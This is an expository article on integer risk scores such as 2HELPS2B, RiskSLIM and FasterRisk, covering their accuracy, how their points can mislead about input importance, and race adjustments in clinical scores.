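The best-documented RiskSLIM score in medical use is 2HELPS2B. Many of the seizures it predicts have no visible signs, so doctors can detect them only with an EEG. Continuous EEG recording is expensive, and hospitals need to know which patients should have it and for how long.

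Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used 5,427 recordings of 4,772 patients at three American hospitals. About one recording in eight included a seizure. They allowed RiskSLIM at most six inputs, with points from −10 to 10. Besides the 2 points for brief rhythmic discharges and 1 for an earlier seizure, the program gave 1 point for each of four other findings:

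- isolated epileptiform discharges (spikes or sharp waves)
- any of three patterns that are mostly on one side of the brain or independent on each side
- a repeating pattern faster than 2 cycles a second
- fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of another pattern

Struck and colleagues tested the method by cross-validation. They split the data into five parts, built a score on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. The average AUC was 0.819 and the calibration error was 2.7%. An ordinary regression built under the same limits ranked patients about as well, with an AUC of 0.821, but its calibration error was 8.9%. The difference in calibration matters to doctors who choose treatments according to the predicted risk.

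Three years later, Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres in the United States and Belgium (*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, 2020). The AUC was 0.804 and the calibration error was 4.0%, within the 5% limit they had set for clinical use.

| Total | Predicted risk | Seizures in original data | Seizures in new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
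| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 | 88% | 84% | 93% (5 or more) |
| 6 | over 95% | 92% | – |

The score performed well, though it underestimated the risk at 2 points in both groups. Restricting the points to small whole numbers may be part of the reason. With m fixed at 1, every point has to multiply the predicted odds of a seizure by 2.72. In both groups, the first point actually multiplied the odds by more than 4, while the third and fourth each multiplied them by 2.1 to 2.5.

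This was a fairly strong test, because the patients were new and most came from hospitals that had not supplied the original data. But it was a review of past records, and the researchers assumed that any finding not recorded was absent.

They also worked out how to use the score after one hour of EEG to decide how long to record. Among patients with no seizure in that hour and a total of 0, about 3% had one within 72 hours, so the researchers considered one hour enough. They recommended 12 hours of recording for a total of 1 and at least 24 hours for 2 or more.

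#### A shorter version

Some of the 2HELPS2B items require a doctor to check for several EEG patterns, so the hospital researchers asked for a version with no more than four inputs. They also wanted limits on which patterns and cut-offs it could combine. RiskSLIM found a certified best score, with an AUC of 0.801, in under 20 minutes. A total of 2 or more means the patient has at least one of three EEG patterns.

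Ustun and Rudin also tried the usual rounding methods, but each broke at least one of the requirements. Six more elaborate methods, which each rounded a pool of 1,100 regressions, produced acceptable scores, but the best AUC was only about 0.75. Without the RiskSLIM result, the hospital might have concluded that its requirements kept accuracy that low.

The researchers then looked at a five-input score with an AUC of 0.816. They decided the improvement wasn't worth the extra time the fifth input could take to check.

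### FasterRisk

RiskSLIM can be slow. Rudin and colleagues say that the best exact methods can handle thousands of cases and tens of inputs within an hour, a long wait for a designer who wants to change a requirement and try again. FasterRisk, by Liu and colleagues, saves time by not proving that its solution is optimal. It works in three steps.

The algorithm first looks for an accurate regression with few inputs, still using decimal weights. It finds the ten best models with one input, tries adding each remaining input to each of them, and keeps the ten best models with two. It repeats this until it reaches the user's limit on the number of inputs. This method, called beam search, is much quicker than testing every combination, but it can miss a good set of inputs if none of the smaller sets within it ranks among the ten best.

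Next, it builds a pool of alternatives by swapping one input at a time. By default, it keeps models whose loss is up to 30% higher than the best model's. This pool is a sample of the Rashomon set, the collection of different models that predict almost equally well. A doctor can choose the model from this pool that makes the most medical sense.

Finally, it turns each model into points. It tries about 20 multipliers, up to the one that makes the largest weight equal to 5, and rounds the scaled weights one at a time. At each step, it chooses which weight to round, and whether to round it up or down, to minimize an upper estimate of the added loss. This sequential rounding lets later choices make up for earlier ones.

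The lasso weights from earlier show why multipliers help. Multiplying 1.45, 0.87, 0.83 and 0.47 by 3.45 gives 5.0, 3.0, 2.9 and 1.6, which round to 5, 3, 3 and 2. Dividing these integers by 3.45 gives 1.45, 0.87, 0.87 and 0.58. These are much closer to the original weights than the 1, 1, 1 and 0 we get by rounding without a multiplier.

Liu and colleagues also proved a limit on how much their rounding can increase the total loss over all n cases:

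increase in loss ≤ √( n × Σᵢ Σⱼ (lᵢxᵢⱼ)² × uⱼ(1 − uⱼ) )

Here xᵢⱼ is the value of input j in case i, lᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the case, and uⱼ is the fractional part of weight j after multiplication. The term uⱼ(1 − uⱼ) is zero when the multiplied weight is a whole number and largest, at 0.25, when it is halfway between two whole numbers. A good multiplier brings most weights close to whole numbers, so rounding can introduce less error.

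#### Speed and accuracy

Liu and colleagues compared RiskSLIM and FasterRisk on six datasets, with a limit of 15 minutes. RiskSLIM finished on the small breast lesion dataset. It ran out of time with more than four inputs on the income data and with more than three on the bank marketing data. On loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO, it finished only with a single input. FasterRisk completes its search within minutes.

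When RiskSLIM runs out of time, it returns the best score it has found. Even so, FasterRisk had the higher AUC on all six datasets, and it stayed ahead when RiskSLIM was given an hour to run. The difference was largest on the FICO data and on criminal records from the COMPAS dataset, both of which have many highly correlated inputs.

FasterRisk's advantage comes from both a faster search and the option of a finer scale, whereas RiskSLIM keeps m at 1. With five inputs, making the scale three times as fine gives up to 3⁵, or 243, times as many possible scores. A FasterRisk score can therefore beat a certified RiskSLIM score without contradicting the certificate, which covers only scores with an m of 1. RiskSLIM is still the better choice for a hospital that has strict requirements or needs to know whether a better score exists.

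### Methods from 2026

Several recent methods change what the program tries to optimise. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, choose points according to how useful the resulting decisions would be. Net benefit is a standard measure of this:

net benefit = (correct warnings / n) − (false alarms / n) × t/(1 − t)

where t is the risk above which the user would act. A doctor who treats anyone with a risk above 20% is accepting up to four false alarms for each correct warning, so each false alarm counts for a quarter of a correct warning. With 80 correct warnings and 120 false alarms among 1,000 patients, the net benefit is 0.08 − 0.03, or 0.05. Chi and Birbil's program maximises this over a range of values of t. In tests on public datasets and a large credit dataset, it achieved high net benefit, with ranking and calibration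 that were competitive with other methods.

*Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) chooses points for ranking, using a substitute for the AUC that is easier to optimise. One of its scores uses six questions and points between −2 and 2 to predict whether a bank's marketing will succeed. The predicted chance of success rises from 0.0% at a total of −6 points to 85.4% at 3 points. A customer gets 1 point if the bank last contacted them after the 25th of the month, a pattern that may be specific to that campaign and not hold for other banks.

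*Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) avoids rounding by adapting boosted trees, which are large collections of small decision trees. The method adds yes-or-no rules one at a time and combines them into points in a single process.

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* describes AgentScore, a system in which language models propose clinical rules that each count for one point, so the total is as easy as possible to calculate. The paper accepts that items can have different points when doctors have more time or software does the adding, because this can improve calibration or separate patients better without much extra work.

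### Equal weights

Burgess gave every item one point in his 1928 work on parole, and the psychologist Robyn Dawes defended this method in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Dawes compared regressions with models that put all inputs on a common scale and weighted them equally, with each weight's sign matching the direction experts expected.

In one example, the equal-weight model predicted the grades of 90 graduate students from 10 facts about them. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with the actual grades, compared with 0.57 for a regression tested on new cases. In another, which involved telling neurosis from psychosis in 861 psychiatric patients, regression did better, with a correlation of 0.46 versus 0.34 for equal weights. With 90 cases and 10 inputs, a regression's weights are partly noise, so ignoring them loses little accuracy. With more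 data, the differences between the weights become reliable enough to improve predictions.

In a more recent benchmark, Ustun and Rudin used six public datasets, with 961 to 41,188 cases, and allowed at most five inputs and points from −5 to 5. The table below gives the AUC on held-out cases, followed by the calibration error in percentage points. "Round and polish" means rounding the coefficients of 1,100 regressions, polishing each result and keeping the best.

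| Prediction | RiskSLIM | Round and polish | Plain rounding | Scale to 5, then round | One point each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.85, 3 | 0.85, 3 | 0.79, 11 | 0.81, 20 | 0.81, 25 |
| Breast cancer | 0.84, 5 | 0.84, 7 | 0.83, 11 | 0.85, 16 | 0.84, 9 |
| Poisonous mushroom | 0.99, 2 | 0.99, 5 | 0.89, 22 | 0.95, 8 | 0.97, 20 |
| Arrest after prison | 0.70, 2 | 0.68, 1 | 0.56, 7 | 0.69, 24 | 0.70, 22 |
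| Spam | 0.93, 12 | 0.91, 16 | 0.62, 15 | 0.88, 30 | 0.86, 33 |
| New bank account | 0.76, 1 | 0.76, 1 | 0.57, 3 | 0.70, 11 | 0.72, 6 |

Plain rounding did badly because it removed so many inputs. The final recidivism score had only one input left, and the bank score had none, so it gave every customer the same 11.9% chance of opening an account. Its calibration looked excellent because that figure was close to the true average of 11.3%.

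Equal weights ranked people surprisingly well. Their AUC matched RiskSLIM's on arrests and breast cancer and was 0.02 to 0.07 lower on the other four tasks. Their predicted risks were much less accurate, but re-estimating m would correct some of that error. One point per item might be good enough for a parole board that only needs to rank prisoners.

The results also show that direct search isn't always necessary. Rounding and polishing came close to RiskSLIM on most tasks and had a smaller calibration error on arrests. This approach fell short mainly in the seizure project, where the score had to meet many requirements at once.

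Ustun and Rudin designed RiskSLIM and chose the comparisons, so some caution about the results is reasonable. They acknowledge that their automated versions of the traditional methods couldn't reproduce the judgement real designers use to pick inputs and scaling factors. For example, a careful designer would probably notice a score with no inputs.

### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity?

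Rudin and colleagues say there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between a model's accuracy and its interpretability, or how easily people can understand it. They say people who can see how a model works can find and fix mistakes in the data, which makes the next version more accurate. They also say that most methods perform about equally well on tabular data, where each column is a meaningful fact such as age or number of strokes. They cite Christodoulou and colleagues' 2019 review of clinical prediction as evidence that even logistic regression is hard to beat.

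A possible explanation is the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict almost equally well. If this set is large, it is more likely to include a simple model. The main practical example is COMPAS, which can use many inputs but doesn't seem to be more accurate than a decision tree that uses only a couple of variables.

But "interpretable" models include much more than points scores, such as full regressions, larger decision trees and models that fit a separate curve for each input. In the same paper, Rudin and colleagues say there is "almost always" a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, particularly for extremely small models. Points scores with five or six items are extremely small, so they may lose accuracy even though there is no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

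The seizure data show how large the cost can be. All of these results come from the same 5,427 recordings, although the two groups of researchers coded the inputs differently:

| Model | Inputs | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal weights, Ustun and Rudin | 29 | 0.844 | 2.6% |
| Decimal weights, Struck and colleagues | 21 | 0.837 | 2.0% |
| 2HELPS2B | 6 | 0.819 | 2.7% |
| RiskSLIM, shorter version | 5 | 0.816 | 3.4% |
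| RiskSLIM, shortest version | 4 | 0.801 | 2.5% |
| Decimal weights, limited to four inputs | 4 | 0.742 | 4.4% |

2HELPS2B's AUC was 0.018 lower than the 21-input model's. In 1,000 random pairs of patients, each with one patient who had a seizure and one who didn't, the 21-input model would rank about 18 more pairs correctly. The shortest version would rank about 43 fewer correctly than the 29-input model. Calibration hardly changed in either case.

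Most of this loss probably comes from dropping inputs rather than from using whole numbers. The four-input RiskSLIM score was much more accurate than the four-input regression with decimals, even though it had to meet more requirements. The comparison somewhat understates how accurate decimals can be, because a better search would have found a better regression. But it shows that a poor choice of inputs can reduce accuracy far more than rounding does.

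The loss in accuracy also depends on the data. A short score loses little when a few inputs carry most of the information and the rest largely repeat it, but it loses more when many weak inputs each add something, as in Rudin and colleagues' rounding example. Spam detection is probably like this, since hundreds of words can each provide a small clue.

The claim that all methods perform about equally on tabular data may also be out of date. In *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) reported that a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial datasets outperformed boosted trees and other established methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. They didn't compare it with optimised points scores, so the size of the difference between those two is unknown.

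A points score can't use images, sound or text directly, because a single pixel or sound sample means little by itself. Someone must first turn the data into a few meaningful facts. With 2HELPS2B, trained readers examine hours of brain recordings and note which patterns are present, so the score's accuracy is limited by the quality of their reading. Rudin and colleagues say that neural networks have the advantage with these kinds of data, and that interpretable versions of them can be just as accurate, but these networks are not points scores.

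## What the points show about the relative importance of inputs

People who receive a prediction often want to know which facts mattered most, and a points table seems to show this directly. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, say that using few inputs and small whole numbers helps users "gauge the influence of each input variable with respect to the others". They add that people are poor at estimating how three or more variables are related, so most users couldn't judge the inputs' relative influence unaided.

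The argument has three premises: all the points are in the same unit, the list is short enough to take in at once, and the numbers are small enough to compare without a calculator. Because the unit is shared, 4 points for one input are worth twice as much as 2 points for another.

### The sleep apnea score

The sleep apnea screen is a good case for checking these premises. It recommends testing anyone who scores more than 1 point. Patients get 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30, 2 more for a BMI of at least 40, and −6 for being female. SLIM chose these five items from 33 yes-or-no facts about 1,922 patients of a hospital sleep laboratory.

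If a man of 50 with a BMI of 41 develops hypertension, the points show at a glance that bringing his BMI below 30 would offset the increase in his score. His total would return to 4, but he would still need the test, because any one of the items is enough to put a man over the threshold. For a man with no other items, 4 points for hypertension and 2 points for a BMI of 30 therefore lead to the same decision.

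Ustun and Rudin report that the doctors they worked with derived a simple rule from the points. A man should be tested if he is 60 or older, has hypertension, or has a BMI of at least 30. A woman should be tested if she has a BMI of at least 40 and either is 60 or older or has hypertension. The rule for women doesn't match the score. A woman of 65 with hypertension and a BMI of 25 has 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 points, so she should be tested according to the score but not according to the rule. The correct rule is to test women who meet at least two of three conditions: being 60 or older, having hypertension, and having a BMI of at least 40.

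The points are visible, so anyone can find this mistake in a minute, which is an advantage over a black box. But the mistake also suggests that five small numbers and a threshold are harder to take in at once than they look.

Points are also less of a shared unit here than in a risk score, where each point is a fixed step in log-odds. The points in a yes-or-no score only have to put patients on the right side of the threshold. Points of 5, 5, 2, 3 and −8, with the same threshold, would classify every possible patient the same way, but hypertension would be worth 2.5 times as much as a BMI of 30 instead of twice as much. SLIM is designed to select smaller numbers when two sets of points do equally well, which partly explains the 2-to-1 ratio.

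Even the plus signs partly reflect the doctors' requirement that the score respect known risk factors. Under that requirement, SLIM could not have given hypertension negative points, regardless of the data.

*Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023) goes further and calls the weights in many linear models only "quasi-explainable". It argues that a weighted sum is easy to interpret when the inputs are all of the same kind, but medical inputs rarely are. A doctor can add up tumour size and other measurements without seeing any medical meaning in the total. Log-odds partly answer this objection because they let readers compare a risk score's items by how much each one multiplies the odds, though they don't explain why the items have that effect.

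### Four meanings of importance

An "important" input could be any of these:

- one that added many points in this case
- one that can make a large difference to someone's total
- one that the score needs in order to be accurate
- one that would change the outcome if somebody changed it

The table shows how many points each input contributes in a given case. It also shows the largest difference an input can make to the score, although the user may have to add up several items to find it. The points alone don't show how much accuracy would be lost by leaving out an input, because that depends on how common each input is and how the inputs overlap. Estimating how a change in an input would affect the outcome requires evidence about causes, such as an experiment.

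An invented score shows how much these can differ. It predicts death within five years, and each point multiplies the odds by 2.72. Smoking adds 1 point, and half of all patients smoke. Taking a certain drug adds 4 points, but doctors prescribe it only for a rare and serious disease, and one patient in 1,000 takes it. Smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to take the drug. A patient who neither smokes nor takes the drug has a risk of 4.7%.

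| Meaning of importance | The drug | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Points for a smoker who doesn't take the drug | 0 | 1 |
| Largest difference to a total | 4 | 1 |
| Fall in AUC without the item | 0.004 | 0.116 |
| Effect of stopping | may raise the risk | probably lowers the risk |

The score's AUC is 0.621 with both items. Removing the drug item barely changes the AUC, because 99.9% of patients don't take the drug, but removing smoking lowers it to 0.505, little better than chance. For the few patients who take the drug, drug use is by far the most informative item in the score.

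An item can have many points and still affect few predictions. In Ustun and Rudin's data on 8,124 mushrooms, a green spore print has the largest weight in a lasso model and is tied for the most points in the SLIM score, but only 72 of the mushrooms have one. Removing the item from the SLIM score could change at most those 72 predictions, or 0.9% of the total. The loss of accuracy would be small, but an error could be serious if it led someone to eat a poisonous mushroom.

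#### Causes

Points can be an even poorer guide to causes. Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems*, built a score to predict violent crime among young people who had grown up in out-of-home care, such as foster care. Having used a weapon adds 9 points, having ever had a job subtracts 9, and a history of petty theft subtracts 10. Young people with a history of petty theft may simply tend to commit other kinds of offence, so the negative points don't show that petty theft makes people less violent.

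The extra point for petty theft also doesn't show that theft matters more than work. The program could use only 0, 1, 9 and 10 as points, with either sign. The score predicts violence when the total, including a constant of −1, is above 0. That happens only for people who have used a weapon, have no history of petty theft and have never had a job. A history of either petty theft or work is enough to rule out a prediction of violence, so the extra point for theft doesn't change anyone's prediction.

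*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a more dangerous case, from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues. A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. They did die less often, but only because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients would have received less of the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

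Lipton also points out that borrowers can improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This lowers their debt ratio without making them any more able to repay.

The sleep apnea score shows which change in BMI would cancel the points for hypertension, but it wasn't built to determine whether losing weight would cancel the extra risk, which is a medical question.

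### Ranges and actual influence

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with good and bad features, have long held that a feature's weight is meaningless unless you know how much the feature varies among the options. Suppose a family looking for a flat says that rent matters more to them than the journey to work. If the rents differ by only £20 a month and the journeys range from 10 to 90 minutes, the journey should still have the larger weight.

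Analysts therefore ask for swing weights. The family imagines a flat that is the worst available on every feature, then says which one feature they would most want to improve from worst to best. If a 10-minute journey is worth five times as much to them as saving £20, journey time gets five times the weight of cost.

The points for a yes-or-no item show how much it can change the total score. For a measurement, the user also has to find the range of values. Each five-year age band in EDACS, the chest pain score, adds only 2 points, but an 80-year-old is six bands above a 50-year-old and so gets 12 more points.

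Ranges are only part of the problem. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) studied indices that combine several measures into one number, such as university league tables. They agree that the ratio of two weights shows how much of one measure would make up for a loss in the other, but they found that the weights hardly ever matched the measures' influence on the results.

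Their measure of influence is the share of the variation in the index that would disappear, on average, if one input were the same for everybody. If the inputs are uncorrelated, it is:

influence of input i = wᵢ²vᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ²vⱼ

where w is an input's weight and v is its variance. For a yes-or-no item that applies to a share q of cases, v is q(1 − q). In the invented score above, smoking has an influence of 94% and the drug, despite its 4 points, has 6%.

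Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If the marks for publications have seven times the variance of the others, they account for 78% of the variation in the overall marks and the others for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for each of the others, but the formula gives 11%, which brings the total to 100%.)

Putting all three marks on the same scale doesn't fully solve the dean's problem. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, a lecturer who does well on one tends to do well on the other, so each has almost three times the influence of publications.

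The weights in published indices can also differ from the inputs' actual influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ranged from 11% for school enrolment to 33% each for income and life expectancy. But the inputs were so strongly correlated that they all had about the same influence, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". For four of the five indices they tried to correct, no set of positive weights could have given the inputs the importance the designers intended.

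These indices have no outcome to predict, so their weights reflect what the designers value, whereas the points in a risk score are usually estimated from data. But the arithmetic is the same in both: the weights or points set how much of one input offsets a given amount of another. A user who reads them as each input's share of influence will often be wrong.

### Nested cut-offs and baselines

Some inputs appear on several lines of a score. A BMI of 41 earns 2 points for passing 30 and 2 more for passing 40, so it counts as much as hypertension, which earns 4. Someone who reads only the line for a BMI of 40 would think a BMI of 41 counts half as much as hypertension.

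This is harder to spot in longer scores. One of the scores that Liu and colleagues built predicts arrest within two years of release. It has four lines for age and three for earlier offences, and the largest number on any line is 4. Adding up the lines gives a different picture:

| Input | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 20 or under | 10 |
| Age | 21 to 23 | 6 |
| Age | 24 to 33 | 4 |
| Age | 34 to 52 | 2 |
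| Age | over 52 | 0 |
| Earlier offences | none | −8 |
| Earlier offences | 1 or 2 | −6 |
| Earlier offences | 3 to 7 | −3 |
| Earlier offences | 8 or more | 0 |

Age can change the total by 10 points and earlier offences by 8. Designers could avoid the problem by printing scores in this form.

How many points an input contributes in a single case also depends on the baseline, which is the group that gets 0. Liu and colleagues print one breast lesion score in two versions. One subtracts 5 points for being under 30, and the other adds 5 for being 30 or older. The risks are identical, but a woman of 40 gets no points for her age in the first version and 5 in the second. The difference between her and a woman of 25 is 5 points in both.

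The sleep apnea score could add 6 points for men instead of subtracting 6 for women, with a threshold of 7 instead of 1. Every decision would stay the same, but being male would become the largest item in every man's total. It is therefore safest to read points as a comparison between two people, or between a person and a stated baseline.

### Rounding

Rounding can exaggerate differences between inputs as well as hide them. Suppose two regression weights are 1.45 and 1.55. Before rounding, they multiply the odds by 4.3 and 4.7. Rounded to 1 and 2 points, they multiply the odds by 2.7 and 7.4.

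Rounding to the nearest integer gives 1 point to weights from 0.5 to 1.5 and 2 points to weights from 1.5 to 2.5. An item with 2 points could therefore have anywhere from about 1 to 5 times the weight of an item with 1 point. For items with 4 and 2 points, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3. A finer scale narrows the range further but requires larger numbers.

Programs that search directly for whole-number points don't round in this way, but they still have to choose from the same few values. None of these ranges includes the uncertainty that comes from limited data, and points tables don't usually show it.

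### When scores tie

The two breast lesion scores by Liu and colleagues give the same points for an irregular shape and for both kinds of margin. But one subtracts 2 points for an oval shape, while the other leaves out oval shape and adds a point at age 45. Their AUCs on the test cases were 0.853 and 0.859. About a fifth of the 961 patients were in the test group, so the difference in AUC is too small to show which score is better.

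An oval shape is worth 2 points in one score and none in the other, and the scores' accuracy gives no reason to prefer either measure of its importance.

This is an example of the Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman took from Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Formally, the Rashomon set contains every model of a given type for which:

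loss of the model ≤ (1 + ε) × loss of the best model

The designer chooses the tolerance ε. A larger ε admits more models, and they usually differ more in which inputs matter. As *VAR* (2025) notes, these differences complicate the usual practice of measuring importance from a single model.

#### Comparing the tied scores

Some of the disagreement between tied scores disappears when we make the same comparison in each. Each lesion in these data has one recorded shape: round, oval, lobular (with a wavy outline) or irregular. The table below converts the points from the two scores above, and from two more from the same project, into effects on the odds of cancer.

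| Score | Test AUC | Irregular rather than oval | Irregular rather than lobular | Aged 65 rather than 40 | Aged 65 rather than 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With oval shape | 0.853 | × 6.2 | × 3.4 | × 2.5 | × 2.5 |
| With two age cut-offs, 45 and 60 | 0.859 | × 3.6 | × 3.6 | × 3.6 | × 3.6 |
| With lobular shape | 0.857 | × 4.5 | × 2.7 | × 2.7 | × 2.7 |
| With lobular shape and an item for under 30 | 0.854 | × 6.2 | × 3.0 | × 3.0 | × 18 |

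The top and bottom scores weigh all the shapes in the table in nearly the same way, even though one subtracts points for an oval shape and the other adds points for a lobular one. They differ mostly in which shapes serve as the baseline.

The four scores also roughly agree on the difference between irregular and lobular lesions, and between women of 65 and 40. They differ widely on women of 25. Three of them have no cut-off below 45, so they give a woman of 25 the same points for age as a woman of 40. A doctor could reasonably rely on the first two comparisons and treat the effect of being very young as unsettled.

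#### Interchangeable inputs

Scores that perform almost equally well can use different inputs. Liu and colleagues built several scores to predict whether a customer would open a bank account after a marketing call. One score subtracts 5 points when an employment indicator is high. Another replaces this with 5 points for a falling employment rate, and has exactly the same loss and AUC. A third uses a high interest rate instead, and its loss is less than 0.01% larger.

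All three items probably reflect the state of the economy when the bank called, yet each score makes a different one look decisive. Measuring how much accuracy falls when an input is removed doesn't show their importance either. A score that contained all three could lose any one of them and stay almost as accurate, but that wouldn't mean that none of them matters.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) measures how misleading a single model's ranking of inputs can be. It compares the ranking from the best decision tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 near-best trees, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The result was 0.71 on diabetes data, 0.02 on steel-annealing data and −0.22 on bank data. Using the best 100 trees instead of only the best one raised these values to 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64. Points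 scores may behave differently from trees, but these results suggest that looking at even a modest number of alternatives makes the ranking much less misleading.

Newer programs make this easier. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) presents a method that can collect the whole Rashomon set for linear models with few inputs, counting each combination of inputs once. The models' weights are decimals, but the set still shows which inputs appear in nearly every good model and which ones can replace each other.

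*Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) finds the lowest possible loss for a whole-number scoring system. It then searches for the fairest or shortest score whose loss is within a chosen distance of that minimum, without listing every score. A designer could use the same approach to find the fewest and the most points that an input receives in any near-best score. A range such as "0 to 3 points" would describe the input more accurately than a single number.

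### Lipton's objection

Lipton argues that the weights of a linear model may seem intuitive but can change with which inputs the designer selects and how they are prepared. In his example, flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Half of a population is frail. Among frail people, 80% get the vaccine, and flu affects 20% of the vaccinated and 30% of the unvaccinated. Among the rest, 20% get the vaccine, and flu affects 2% of the vaccinated and 4% of the unvaccinated. The vaccine helps both groups. But across the whole population, 16.4% of vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 9.2% of unvaccinated people, because most vaccinated people are frail.

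If one point multiplies the odds by 2.72, a score without a frailty item would give vaccination +1 point, and adding that item would change it to −1. Both scores describe the data correctly, but someone who read the +1 as advice would skip the vaccine.

The way designers prepare the data can be just as confusing. A loan score by Liu and colleagues uses the number of months since a lender last checked the applicant's credit, with −8 meaning that the figure is missing. An applicant with a missing figure gets −4 points on one line and +2 on another. A reader who doesn't know the code could easily think the −4 reflects the applicant's behaviour.

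One reply is that an input's points describe only what it adds to the other inputs, so they naturally change when the set of other inputs changes. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) supports part of this reply. It says that the weights fully describe a linear model and, if the inputs are on a common scale, faithfully show what each input contributes to a prediction. But it also calls the label "intrinsically interpretable" misleading, because a model that is simple for an expert may be almost a black box to someone else.

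This reply works for questions about the score, such as why a patient's total is 6, but not for the questions many readers will have about the disease.

Another reply is that complicated models have the same problem and make it harder to see. A black box trained without information on frailty would also predict more flu for vaccinated people. In a points table, a doctor can see the +1 for vaccination, realise that something is missing and ask for another item. This is a good argument for visible points, but it works only if the reader already knows that vaccines work. A wrong sign on an unfamiliar input could easily go unnoticed.

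Requiring the expected sign, as the sleep apnea doctors did, prevents embarrassing results. But unless the designers also add the missing input, the program may give vaccination 0 points, and the table would no longer contain any clue that something was wrong.

Lipton says linear models seem to have a better record than neural networks as tools for learning about the world, although he knows of no theoretical reason why they must. He objects to calling them interpretable without saying in what sense. A short points score easily meets one of his definitions, that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It meets another, that each part has an intuitive meaning, only if readers know the baseline, the range and the other items in the score.

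Biased data can also change the points. Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018), in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, note that learning programs are designed for accuracy, and that it is unclear how data from an unrepresentative group affect a model's interpretability. The sleep apnea score, for example, used data only from patients at a sleep laboratory, 77% of whom had the condition. Its points may not describe the trade-offs between age, weight and blood pressure among people who have never had a reason to visit such a laboratory.

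## How visible points expose contested inputs

A published points table lets people who didn't build a score dispute it. They can see which facts count, how much each one counts, and whose result would change if an item were removed. Judging by clinical scores that give points for race and sex, outsiders can easily find doubtful items, but replacing them with something better is slower and harder.

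### Points for race

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) listed American clinical tools that adjust their results for a patient's race. Some are points scores and others are regressions with decimal weights.

| Tool | What it predicts | Adjustment for race | Other items, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get With The Guidelines–Heart Failure | death in hospital | +3 points if not Black | – |
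| STONE | a stone in the tube from kidney to bladder | +3 points out of 13 if not Black | blood in the urine, +3 |
| Vaginal birth after caesarean | a successful vaginal birth | −0.671 if Black, −0.680 if Hispanic | earlier vaginal birth, +0.888 |
| Kidney Donor Risk Index | failure of a transplanted kidney | +0.179 if the donor is Black | donor's diabetes, +0.130 |

In the STONE score, being white rather than Black adds 3 points, the same as having blood in the urine. Doctors know what blood in the urine means, so they can easily question whether skin colour is equally good evidence of a stone.

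An adjustment matters most near a threshold. Suppose a hospital refers heart-failure patients to a cardiologist if they have 50 points or more. A Black man with 48 points isn't referred, but a white man with identical test results has 51 points and is referred. In the caesarean calculator, the coefficient of −0.671 for Black women roughly halves the odds of success. If the calculator predicts a 70% chance for a white woman, it predicts 54% for an otherwise identical Black woman. A doctor who recommends attempting labour only above 60% would give the two women different advice.

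Vyas and colleagues object to the heart-failure item because the American Heart Association gives no reason for it and because it could direct care away from Black patients. They don't argue that the 3 points fit the data badly. They also cite a 2019 study of a Boston emergency department, where Black and Latino patients with heart failure were less likely than white patients to be admitted to the cardiology service, though the study doesn't show that the score caused the difference.

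Outsiders can sometimes find such an adjustment without a points table. One heart surgery calculator uses more than 60 variables, but anyone can run it. Changing one low-risk patient's race from white to Black raised the predicted chance of death from 0.492% to 0.586%. However, outsiders can only test one patient at a time this way, while a points table shows the adjustment for everyone.

#### What has changed

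Members of Congress cited the article in a letter to the American College of Cardiology. In September 2020, the American Heart Association (2020) told a congressional committee chairman that other variables, such as ZIP code and income, predicted deaths in hospital better than race did. The association had brought together experts to revise the heart-failure score. By 2025, *Is pharmacogenetics being racialized?* was describing the 3 points as part of the "previous" score.

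MDCalc's online calculator, *GWTG-Heart Failure Risk Score*, still includes race but makes it optional because it "may or may not provide better estimates". So two doctors could get different totals for the same patient.

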